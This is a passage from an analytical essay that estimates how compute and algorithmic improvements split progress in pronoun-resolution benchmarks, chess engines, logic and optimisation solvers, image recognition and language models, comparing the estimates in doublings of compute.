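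| 10,234 | 75.8% | None (the largest scored 70.2%) | Over 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |

RoBERTa's size and original training are the same in every row. Increasing the number of labels fourfold, from 640 to 2,558, had about the same effect on its score as ten times as much compute had on GPT-3's. A ratio between a fine-tuned model and a zero-shot one therefore depends heavily on how many labelled problems the researchers could get. At the rates Sakaguchi and colleagues paid, writing and checking the problems cost about $22,000. The comparison should include this expense, but there is no natural way to convert it to FLOP.

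The kind of training problem matters as well as the number. Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered their collection to remove problems that simple classifiers could solve. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa on only the 9,248 remaining training problems, it did no better than chance, but it scored about 75% when they used a similar number from the unfiltered set. The model apparently needed some of the easier problems to learn the task.

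The gains from adding labels also shrank. The last fourfold increase, to 40,938 problems, added 3.5 points on the validation set. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that matching people would take more than 118,000 problems, but if each fourfold increase added 3.5 points, it would take well over ten million. Larger models and training on several tasks reached human level without a dataset of that size.

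A fair comparison gives both models the same labelled problems, as with BERT and RoBERTa, or gives them to neither.

### A compute-equivalent gain between two models without labels

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, tested several families of models on the WinoGrande validation problems without fine-tuning. They used the same partial scoring for all of them, which makes a compute comparison possible:

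1. Choose two models with matching scores. OPT, a model that Meta released in 2022, scored 69% in its 66-billion-parameter version. Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 2023 scored 70%.
2. Estimate OPT's training compute. Meta planned its training for 300 billion tokens, so the total is 6 × 66 billion × 300 billion, or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. Do the same for LLaMA. One trillion tokens give about 4 × 10²² FLOP.
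4. Divide the first figure by the second. LLaMA needed about a third of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 3.

The result is rough, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1, meaning no gain, to 5. OPT's text collection held only 180 billion tokens, and if training had stopped after one pass through it, the gain would be 1.8. A sampling error of one point would also change the gain by a factor of about 1.5, because going from 13 to 66 billion parameters raised OPT's score by four points and took five times the compute.

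The gain also includes the effect of the balance between model size and amount of training text. OPT had fewer than five tokens per parameter and LLaMA about 150, and neither is close to the best use of a training budget. Two models with a better balance could give a different ratio, even with the same kind of text and the same design.

Training on synthetic text, written by other language models, seems to give a much larger gain. In 2023 Microsoft trained phi-1.5-web, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on filtered web pages, computer code and synthetic textbook-like passages meant to teach common sense. It scored 74.0% on WinoGrande zero-shot, about the same as LLaMA with 13 billion parameters. Meta reported 73.0% for LLaMA, and Gevers and colleagues measured 72%, so the match does not depend on Meta's testing method.

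Phi-1.5-web processed 300 billion tokens in training, which took 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. LLaMA 13B took about 8 × 10²², 34 times as much. Microsoft also trained a model of the same size as Phi-1.5-web on filtered web pages alone, which scored 60.4%. The choice of text therefore raised the score by up to 13.6 points at a fixed size, more than twice what Trinh and Le gained from their stories.

But 34 is too high if we count the compute used to write the textbook-like passages. They came to about 20 billion tokens. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model as large as GPT-3 would have used 7 × 10²¹ FLOP to write them, three times as much as training phi-1.5-web. Including that compute cuts the gain from 34 to about 9. This still leaves out the compute used to train the model that wrote the passages. As with distillation, whether to count that depends on whether the larger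 model would exist anyway.

### Shortcuts and pairs

A high score is less impressive if a model can find the answer without understanding the sentence. Such shortcuts affect the split between compute and method mainly when they help one model more than the other. Fine-tuning is a likely source of this imbalance, because thousands of practice problems can teach a model the habits of the people who wrote them.

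Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, checked whether models use shortcuts by deleting information a person would need. A model that still beats chance must be using some other clue. One version of each problem leaves out both candidates, so the trophy sentence becomes "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Another keeps only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large".

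They also proposed a stricter way to score. A model gets credit only if it answers both sentences of a pair correctly, which reduces the score for independent guessing from 50% to 25%. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande, gave these results:

| Test and version | Single sentences | Both sentences of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| WSC273, complete | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| WSC273, without candidates | 60.7% | 40.4% |
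| WSC273, pronoun part only | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| WinoGrande, complete | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande, without candidates | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| WinoGrande, pronoun part only | 53.1% | 22.3% |

WSC273 contains clues that its expert writers missed, and WinoGrande contains fewer. In one WSC273 problem, a man has broken his ankles and walks with crutches, and "they" will soon be unnecessary. The word "unnecessary" fits crutches far better than ankles, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

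But such clues explain little of RoBERTa's score. Earlier researchers had identified 37 sentences in WSC273 that word association could solve. Without those sentences, RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 89.7 to 89.5%, and its score on pairs from 79.4 to 79.1%.

Any model that makes mistakes will lose points when it must get both sentences in a pair right, so the ten-point drop from single sentences to pairs is not evidence of shortcuts either. But the two scores together show what kind of mistakes RoBERTa made. Of 136 pairs in WSC273, it got both sentences right in 108 and exactly one right in the other 28. Because the correct answer changes within each pair, RoBERTa must have picked the same noun twice in all 28 failures, even though the word that determines the meaning had changed. In WinoGrande, it picked the same noun twice in 74 of 284 pairs and got both sentences wrong in 44.

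WinoGrande's filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. RoBERTa scored about 84% on these unpaired sentences and 71.5% on complete pairs, so the usual average of 78% overstates its accuracy on true Winograd schemas.

### How much small models knew before fine-tuning

Elazar and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the word that differs between the two sentences, and had the model choose between the two possible words. For "the trophy is too ...", it should choose "large" over "small". RoBERTa scored 73.9% on WSC273 this way but 54.9% on WinoGrande. When it had to get both sentences of a WinoGrande pair right, it scored 12.5%.

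RoBERTa's score of 12.5% on WinoGrande is well below the 25% expected from independent guesses, although Elazar and colleagues describe its performance as random. The score is this low because RoBERTa usually chose the same word whichever noun the sentence contained, in about 85% of pairs as implied by the two scores. It mostly relied on how likely each word was in general and ignored the context.

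They concluded that the models had learned most of their apparent common sense from the labelled problems. They doubted that this was a good way to learn it, because a practice problem that depends on steel being hard teaches a model nothing about styrofoam. But they acknowledge that one model, ALBERT, may already have had some of the knowledge and needed practice in using it. Its learning curve rose suddenly after about 500 examples, which are too few to teach a model much about the world.

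The conclusion fits larger models poorly. LLaMA and phi-1.5-web scored 70% or more on WinoGrande without fine-tuning on labelled pronoun problems, so ordinary training can teach much of what the test requires. The labels probably supplied knowledge or skill that models of RoBERTa's size and generation did not get from text alone.

### Paraphrases and memorised questions

By the 2020s, many of the test questions were on the web, where developers collect training text. According to Gevers and colleagues, RedPajama, an open collection modelled on LLaMA's training data, contains 58% of the original Winograd problems. They found only 22 of the 1,267 WinoGrande validation problems in it, mostly quoted in academic papers. They found none in the Pile, the collection used for the Pythia models.

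Twenty-two problems are 1.7% of the set, so if LLaMA would have answered 70% of them correctly anyway, memorising all 22 would raise its score by only half a point. The researchers found no significant advantage on these problems, though 22 are too few to detect a small one. Their search could miss reworded copies. It also covered only the main training text, and developers may have used the questions in later stages of training.

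Gevers and colleagues then paraphrased the validation problems so that the missing noun came last. The trophy problem, for instance, could become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too large is the ...". Every model did worse:

| Model | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 63% | 52% |
| OPT, 66 billion | 69% | 58% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 70% | 58% |
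| LLaMA, 65 billion | 77% | 67% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 78% | 70% |

The researchers took the drop in scores on the paraphrases as a sign that WinoGrande makes models look better at reasoning than they are. But the paraphrases also changed the scoring, which may be a simpler explanation. Partial scoring compares the probabilities of the words after the noun, and the paraphrases put the noun at the end. The researchers therefore had to compare the probabilities of the nouns themselves, so a model's general preference for one noun could affect its answer, as in full scoring. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the new wording and the new scoring, and they plan a version of the test that would.

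The paraphrases hardly change the compute-equivalent gain of LLaMA over OPT. The two models also score equally on the new wording, so whatever makes the paraphrases harder does not seem to favour either model. Comparisons on the original WSC273 are less reliable because models from different years had seen different numbers of its questions, and a newer model could score higher for that reason alone.

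### What a high score was supposed to prove

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern had hoped that only a system with common sense could pass their test. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Morgenstern and three other researchers later judged the test natural for people and easy to mark but inadequate as a measure of commonsense reasoning. Davis and Morgenstern concluded that they had wrongly assumed a machine would have to solve the problems the way people do. A fine-tuned model might use the fact that large things do not fit into small ones to resolve a pronoun, but be unable to use that fact for anything else.

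They also point out how little the questions cover. Only one schema deals with what people know about other people's beliefs, for example, and hardly any involve crafts or farming. Even when models chose the right noun, they often could not pick the correct explanation for that choice. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever techniques for one narrow task without advancing language understanding.

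Saba (2018) argued in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, a reply to Trinh and Le, that methods based on data cannot be serious models of the reasoning that language understanding requires.

However, there is some evidence that what a model learns from pronouns is useful for at least one other task. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande and then tested it on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. It scored 84.4% without any training on COPA. When the model was also trained on COPA, training it on WinoGrande first raised its score from 86.4% to 90.6%. The researchers warn that hidden clues in both tests could be part of the reason.

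Hofstadter's prediction fits models fine-tuned on thousands of pronoun problems fairly well. It does not fit GPT-3, which did nearly as well without such practice, even if memorised questions helped. The case against the test is strong, but it does not prove that the models lack common sense, because they could have it even if the test is too weak to establish it.

### Written-out reasoning and the type of task

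A method that greatly improves one language task can do almost nothing for another. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means telling a model to write out its reasoning. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between this method and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

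They also ran their own tests on 14 models. The average gains below, calculated from their zero-shot results, show how much the benefit varies:

| Test | What it covers | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 52 points |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mostly logic, counting and procedures | 15 points |
| FOLIO | Formal logic in everyday language | 7 points |
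| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 3 points |
| WinoGrande | Pronoun resolution | 2 points |
| PIQA | Practical physical tasks | 0 points |

Sprague and colleagues found that up to 95% of the gain from writing out steps on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Their explanation is that writing out steps mainly helps a model calculate and manipulate symbols. A pronoun problem requires everyday knowledge and hardly any calculation.

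Written reasoning modestly helped the strongest models on WinoGrande, more than the average suggests. It raised GPT-4o's score from 86.5 to 89.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 85.7 to 89.4%, removing about a quarter of their mistakes. In school mathematics, it removed 90% of GPT-4o's mistakes. Four of the 14 models did slightly worse on WinoGrande when they wrote out their reasoning.

Two models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family allow a direct comparison between the effects of this method and of size. Meta trained both on about the same amount of text, so the 70-billion-parameter model took about nine times as much training compute as the 8-billion-parameter one.

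| | WinoGrande | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, direct answer | 63.3% | 18.5% |
| 8 billion, written reasoning | 66.5% | 85.4% |
| 70 billion, direct answer | 81.2% | 37.0% |

Model size improved accuracy more than written reasoning did on WinoGrande, but less on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. On WinoGrande, using the larger model added 17.9 points and written reasoning added 3.2. On GSM8K, the larger model added 18.5 points and written reasoning added 66.9. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of compute between the two sizes, written reasoning had a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5-fold on WinoGrande. The gain on GSM8K was more than ninefold, because the small model with reasoning far outscored the large one without it.

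These gains don't account for the extra compute that each written-out answer takes. Sprague and colleagues note that a fair test would give direct answering the same amount of compute, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

Their models also reasoned because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this improves scores on some benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Applying that estimate to pronoun resolution would be a mistake without evidence from a pronoun test. WinoGrande could not show a large gain, because GPT-4o with written reasoning was already within about four points of the human score.

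## Converting the estimates to one scale across domains

Estimates of compute's share of progress range from 23 to 88% in chess and from 58 to 95% for language models, but these percentages are shares of different things. The 23% from the Rebel match is a share of Elo points over 25 years, while the 88% from tournament records is a share of the statistical variation among programs built over 62 years. The 60 to 95% that Ho and colleagues give for scaling is a share of the fall in predicted perplexity between pairs of models, some only a year apart. Elo points can't be converted to perplexity, so we can't use these figures to determine whether compute mattered more in chess or in language.

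Both contributions can, however, be expressed as doublings of compute:

1. Find the factor H by which compute grew over the period.
2. Find the factor A by which better algorithms reduced the compute needed for the same performance.
3. Take the base-2 logarithm of each factor to get doublings.
4. Divide compute's doublings by the total: share = log₂ H / (log₂ H + log₂ A).

For example, if hardware became 20 times faster and algorithms 9 times more efficient, compute supplied 4.3 doublings and algorithms 3.2, so compute's share is 58%. Logarithms are the right choice because gains multiply. Two tenfold gains in a row make a hundredfold gain, and the logarithm of the combined gain is the sum of the two separate logarithms.

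The method needs two factors for each domain. These are available for chess, language models, and several other fields where researchers have compared old and new methods.

### Image recognition and reinforcement learning

Hernandez and Brown estimated the 44-fold gain in image recognition by retraining published networks, mostly with the recommended settings. The target was AlexNet's "top-5" accuracy of 79.1%, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 1/22 as many passes through the images as AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

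The 44-fold figure depends on details of training. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Changing how the learning rate fell during training often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4. Such errors matter less when gains are counted in doublings. With an 11-fold improvement in hardware, compute's share is 39% if the algorithmic gain is 44-fold and 41% if it is 30-fold.

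Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a faster rate from published results. In their formula, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data. The input to the compute curve is

α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute).

A doubling of compute adds α_compute × ln 2, and each year of better algorithms adds α_year. Better algorithms therefore add as much as a doubling of compute every ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 years, or about eight months. The average over many resamples of the data is nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

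Over seven years, a nine-month doubling time gives 9.3 doublings, a 650-fold gain instead of 44-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons why the 44-fold figure is lower. AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which favours older networks. Retraining old networks with modern software also gives them faster code libraries, so the comparison misses that part of progress. With their nine-month estimate, compute's share falls to 27%, and the ends of the interval give 14% and 51%.

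*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) examines how much experience a program needs to reach a given score on Atari video games and continuous control tasks. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, the best programs' efficiency doubled every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the score.

Dorner's rates count interactions with the simulated environment, not computing operations. A method that needs half as many interactions but three times as many operations per interaction takes 1.5 times as much compute. Some of the advances behind the trend, such as learning a model of the environment, may well have this effect. Reinforcement learning therefore cannot go into a table of compute doublings without further measurements.

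### Logic solvers swapped across 20 years

The swap experiment on SAT solvers comes from Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran three old and three new solvers on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The cells show how many problems each of the three solved:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
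|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996, 2001 and 2003 | 73, 48, 37 | 76, 71, 93 |
| Solvers from 2016, 2019 and 2019 | 106, 98, 77 | 188, 190, 195 |

New solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 problems, and old solvers on the new computer solved 80. These averages are enough to estimate how many of the doublings came from algorithms and how many from compute, even without knowing exactly how much faster the new computer was. If the averages had been equal, better algorithms would have matched the new computer's speed advantage, and algorithms and compute would each have supplied half the doublings. Because the new solvers on the old computer did slightly better, compute's share is a little under half.

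About half of the gain appeared only when new solvers ran on new hardware. The new computer alone raised the average number of problems solved by 27, and the new solvers alone raised it by 41, but the two together raised it by 138, 70 more than the sum of the separate gains. The oldest solver, Grasp, solved only three more problems after 20 years of hardware improvements.

The choice of problems influenced these numbers. Fichte and colleagues wanted problems that were challenging for modern solvers but could still be tried on old ones. They rejected recent competition problems partly because some were too large to run on the old computer, so the experiment doesn't measure progress on the largest problems.

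### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming finds the best solution to a planning problem in which the costs and limits are all linear, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a set of nutritional requirements. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send, which makes the problems much harder to solve.

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared the fastest old commercial solver's time on each problem with the fastest new one's, using solvers from the two ends of that period. They measured the hardware gain separately by running the same old solver on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7. On 33 linear problems, the i7 was 21 times faster on average, and the speedups ranged from 16 to nearly 47 times. A test with a different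 method gave a speedup of 20 times.

"Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020" estimates that hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms improved about 9-fold for linear programming and 50-fold for mixed-integer programming. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for about 58% of the progress in linear programming and 43% in mixed-integer programming.

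Some of the algorithmic gain may depend on hardware. New solvers could use up to eight processor threads, whereas the main hardware test used one. If running in parallel accounts for a factor of 2 in the solvers' gains, crediting that factor to hardware instead raises compute's share to 71% for linear programming and 53% for mixed-integer programming.

An error in the other direction is probably larger. For 149 problems in a standard mixed-integer collection, no old solver could finish within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. Koch and colleagues left such problems out of the average speed-up because the result would depend on the time limit they chose. According to Ho and colleagues, new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these problems, which make up 62% of the collection. That is a software speed-up of at least 830-fold, which would put compute's share at 31% or less.

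A survey of optimisation methods, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), gives total speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude for mixed-integer programming since the early 2000s. If hardware supplied a factor of 20, it would account for 43% of the orders of magnitude at the low end and 22% at the high end.

### Most algorithms do not improve this fast

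Grace's warning that people notice problems where progress is fast applies to these studies too. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that their tasks had all received large investments and shown widely recognised progress.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) drew on a broader sample of 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped the known methods for each problem into an algorithm family. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, around half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 30 to 43% had improved faster than hardware for problems with a million items.

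In the algorithm families that stagnated, compute accounts for close to 100% of progress. A table of chess, solvers and neural networks covers only areas where algorithms improved, so its average would be a poor guess for an arbitrary computing task.

The size of the problem matters because a better algorithm often gives a larger speedup on a larger problem. Suppose an old method takes N² steps for N items and a new one takes 1,000 × N. With 1,000 items they are equally fast, but with a million items the new method is 1,000 times faster. Similarly, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute, so the language estimates depend on the amount of compute at which the two are compared.

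### The estimates in doublings

The shares in this table are calculated from the studies' factors and do not appear in the studies. The image-recognition row counts only hardware improvement, while the language row counts all growth in training compute.

| Comparison | Compute | Algorithms | Compute doublings | Algorithm doublings | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 to 13, 2013–2021 | 8× | 32× | 3.0 | 5.0 | 38% |
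| Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13, 1996–2021 | 200× | 800× | 7.6 | 9.6 | 44% |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 11× | 44× | 3.5 | 5.5 | 39% |
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 20× | 9× | 4.3 | 3.2 | 58% |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | 20× | 50× | 4.3 | 5.6 | 43% |
| Language models, 2014–2023 | 1,000,000× | 22,000× | 19.9 | 14.4 | 58% |

Measured in doublings, compute's shares of progress all lie between 38% and 58%. In the original units, compute appeared to supply less than a quarter of progress in the long chess comparison and at least 60% in language. Converting to doublings changes these figures to 44% and 58%, which narrows the gap from at least 37 percentage points to 14.

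Even that gap is within the margin of error. The 95% interval for Ho and colleagues' doubling time implies a language share of 44 to 72%. The time limits in the Rebel match suggest that the program's search grew 35-fold instead of 200-fold, which would make the Rebel share 35%. Adamczewski (2022), cited by Erdil and Besiroglu, found that hardware had been roughly twice as important as software in chess, which would be a share of about 67%, higher than the language figure.

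### The level at which the gain is measured

In the Rebel comparison, hardware accounts for 23% of the Elo points but 44% of the doublings. The shares differ because Stockfish 13 gains far more from a fast computer than Rebel does, and the two calculations treat this advantage differently.

The factor of 800 comes from slowing Stockfish down to Rebel's level, but one could instead speed Rebel up to Stockfish's level. Rebel gained 274 Elo points from 7.6 doublings of compute, or 36 points per doubling, and was still 941 points behind. At that rate, it would need another 26 doublings to catch up. Compute's share would then be 7.6 of 33.7 doublings, or 23%, the same as its share of the Elo gain. Since each doubling tends to add fewer points than the last, Rebel would need more than 26 further doublings, and compute's share would be lower.

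Even when converted to doublings, the estimates depend on whether the systems are compared at the old one's performance level or the new one's. Using the new system's level, which is harder to reach, still attributes more of the progress to algorithms.

The factors in the table are not all for the same level of performance. The image-recognition and Rebel factors are for the old system's level, and the solver factors come mostly from problems that old programs could finish. The factor of 32 for the two versions of Stockfish, however, is for the new program's level. Slowing Stockfish 13 down would probably have given a smaller factor and a higher share for compute. The language estimate assumes that the saving is the same at every level, but controlled retraining contradicts this.

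Koch and colleagues describe how the balance changes over the life of a single mixed-integer problem. Making an unsolvable problem solvable almost always takes a better algorithm. Algorithms and hardware then both shorten the solving time, until the problem is easy and only faster hardware helps. In their examples comparing old solvers on the Pentium III with new ones on the i7, one problem was solved 33 times faster and another nearly 44,000 times faster. If hardware supplied a factor of 20 in both cases, its share was 86% for the first and 28% for the second, although both come from the same field and the same 20 years.

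### A lower estimate for language

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold algorithmic gain for language models from 2012 to 2023, or 11.7 doublings. At the rate they use, 4.1-fold a year, compute grew about 5.5 million-fold over the same 11 years, or 22.4 doublings. Compute's share is then 66%, compared with 58% using the larger estimate of the algorithmic gain.

Compute's share is less uncertain than the gain itself. Across the gain's range of 485-fold to 35,860-fold, the share stays between 60 and 72%.

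Gundlach and colleagues also report a wider range, from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, which would put compute's share between 52 and 85%. They get this range by changing the exponents without adjusting the rest of the formula. The resulting curves no longer match the measured losses, so the narrower range deserves more weight. Under either range, compute supplied more than half of the doublings in language, provided that all growth in training compute counts.

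### Better hardware instead of higher spending

The table measures desktop computers for chess and mathematical programming, but the computing budgets of large laboratories for language. The million-fold growth in compute for language came largely from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.

If chips deliver twice as much computation for the same price every two years, hardware improved about 23-fold between 2014 and 2023, or 4.5 doublings. Higher spending and other changes in how developers used the chips must then account for the remaining 44,000-fold growth, or 15.4 doublings. Counting hardware improvement alone has a large effect on language's position:

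| Comparison | All growth in compute | Hardware improvement only |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 to 13 | 38% | 38% |
| Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13 | 44% | 44% |
| Image recognition | 80% (to 2018) | 39% |
| Language, from published results | 58% | 24% |
| Language, from retraining | 66% | 32% |

The 80% for image recognition in the first column is based on the growth of the largest training runs in any field of AI, so it is a rough upper estimate for that task. The chess shares are the same in both columns because higher spending played little part in those experiments.

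Compute's share is higher for language than for chess in the first column, but lower in the second. The claim that compute matters more in language than in chess is therefore true or false depending on whether spending is counted.

The language figures in the second column are probably too low, because algorithmic gains that depend on scale would have been smaller if compute budgets had grown only as fast as hardware improved. For very small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 20-fold gain from algorithms and a 32-fold gain from a decade of better hardware, which makes hardware's share 54%.

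Spending and algorithms are also hard to separate. Hernandez and Brown point out that a developer can use more chips at once only if there is a way to train one model productively on all of them, and finding that way is a scientific problem. Part of the growth in compute that seems to come from spending is therefore due to better methods.

### Different periods

For linear programming, Koch and colleagues cite work by Bixby that found three orders of magnitude of speedup from machines and three from algorithms between 1987 and 2001. Compute's share was therefore 50%, a little lower than the 58% for the two decades after 2001.

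Mixed-integer programming shows a similar change, if the most optimistic figures are right. Hernandez and Brown found that solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, while hardware itself improved 1,500-fold. That is 19.4 doublings from algorithms and 10.6 from compute, so compute's share is 35%. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that uses such solvers, cites a 780,000-fold machine-independent gain from 1991 to 2015. Assuming hardware doubled in speed every two years, compute's share is 38%. Both shares are lower than the 43% for 2001 to 2020.

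Koch and colleagues report a far smaller estimate for nearly the same years, from Lodi, who compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of the solver CPLEX and found an average speed-up of 68-fold. A 13-month doubling time would have produced a speed-up of about 28,000-fold over those 16 years. The two measurements probably treat unsolved problems differently. Lodi stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, and the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within that limit, compared with 67% for the 2007 version. With a 68-fold gain, compute's share would be 57%. Hernandez and Brown also warn that the chief executive of a solver company designed the benchmark behind their figure and had an incentive to show rapid progress.

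In chess, compute's share appears to rise from 38% to 44% when measured over a longer period, although hardware's share of Elo falls. Neither change is good evidence of a trend, because the two comparisons measure the algorithmic gain at different levels of play. Also, if search grew 35-fold, compute's share over the longer period would be below 38%.

For language models, the most important change since 2023 is in what counts as algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report* puts compute growth at about 5-fold a year. With a threefold yearly gain from better pre-training algorithms, compute accounts for 59% of the doublings, almost the same as in the table. With Anson Ho's guess of a tenfold yearly gain from all stages of training, compute's share is 41%.

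### Rankings that survive

Few rankings hold under all of these changes. After 2001, compute accounts for a larger share of progress in linear programming than in mixed-integer programming, even if some of the parallel speed-up is credited to hardware. The order was probably the same in the 1990s, but Lodi's lower estimate would reverse it. Compute's share is larger in language than in either chess comparison under both language estimates, but not when only better hardware is counted as compute.

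Speed separates the domains more clearly than shares do. Dividing the doublings by the length of each period gives:

| Comparison | Compute doublings per year | Algorithm doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 to 13 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rebel 6 to Stockfish 13 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Image recognition, hardware only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0.2 | 0.3 |
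| Language, from published results | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Language, from retraining | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Compute for language models grew at least five times as fast as in the chess comparisons. Their algorithms also improved faster, though by a smaller and less certain margin. The low end of Gundlach and colleagues' narrower range is 0.8 doublings a year, which is only slightly above the rate for Stockfish and below the 0.9 that Hernandez and Brown found for mixed-integer solvers. We therefore can't be confident that algorithms improved faster for language models than in any other field. Compute for language models, however, grew much faster than in the other domains under every estimate that includes spending.

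### What could explain the remaining differences

Spending is the best-supported explanation for the difference between language and chess. It accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute doublings in language between 2014 and 2023, while spending on hardware for chess programs fell after 1997. Removing the effect of spending reverses the order of the two domains.

A second difference is that the chess rows count compute used for search, while the language row counts compute used for training. The compute used to train Stockfish 13's neural network therefore appears in the table as better algorithms. Nobody has measured how many doublings should move from algorithms to compute to correct for this, but the comparison with Stockfish 3 covers only eight, so moving one would raise compute's share by 12.5 points, to 50%.

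Diminishing returns explain much of the gap between published percentages, but less of the gap that remains after conversion to one scale. When each doubling of search adds fewer Elo points, even a large increase in compute accounts for only a small share of the Elo gain. Counting doublings instead corrects this when the programs are compared at the old program's level of play. At the new program's level, the algorithmic gain comes out very large, because the old program would need many more doublings to play that well.

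Fields may also differ in how much room there is for better algorithms. Koch and colleagues say that theoretical progress in linear programming has been quite limited, whereas developers of mixed-integer solvers found many new techniques. That fits the smaller algorithmic gain in linear programming. In language, Hernandez and Brown calculate that the transformer matched a translation model from 2014 with one sixty-first of the compute, or nearly six doublings of efficiency in three years.

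This last explanation is difficult to test because nobody knows how efficient the best possible algorithm would be. A slow decade could mean that a field has little left to discover, or that few people were looking. Young fields may also benefit from a burst of early discoveries, in which case the difference between language models and 50-year-old solver research would reflect the ages of the fields more than the tasks.

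### Why pronoun resolution does not fit in the table

A row for Winograd problems would need a factor for algorithms, and the available data do not determine one. The two best zero-shot WinoGrande scores among large models of their years show the difficulty. GPT-3 scored 70.2% in 2020, and PaLM scored 81.1% in 2022 with eight times as much training compute. Compute therefore supplied three doublings. To find the contribution of everything else, one has to estimate how much compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to gain the remaining points:

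| Assumed gain per tenfold compute | Source of the assumption | Total doublings for 10.9 points | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 points | Middle-sized GPT-3 models | 4.2 | about 70% |
| 5.8 points | All eight GPT-3 models | 6.2 | 48% |
| 2.0 points | The two largest GPT-3 models | 18.1 | 17% |

All three slopes come from the same eight models, and the data give no strong reason to prefer one. The slope at the top covers the right range of scores, but it reflects a model trained on too little text for its size. The steeper slopes come from smaller models, and accuracy may rise more slowly as it approaches the human level of 94%. Each score also has a sampling error of more than a point.

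Fine-tuned models raise a different difficulty, because the human work of writing labelled problems has no natural equivalent in FLOP. Leaving that work out would attribute to algorithms whatever the model learned from those examples.

The closest thing to a usable factor is the threefold saving in compute from OPT to LLaMA on WinoGrande, with a plausible range of 1 to 5. The model trained on synthetic textbooks improved on LLaMA 34-fold, or about 9-fold counting the compute used to write the textbooks. Algorithms therefore supplied between zero and five doublings of efficiency, depending on the pair. These doublings can't be compared with growth in compute, because the more efficient model in each pair used less of it.
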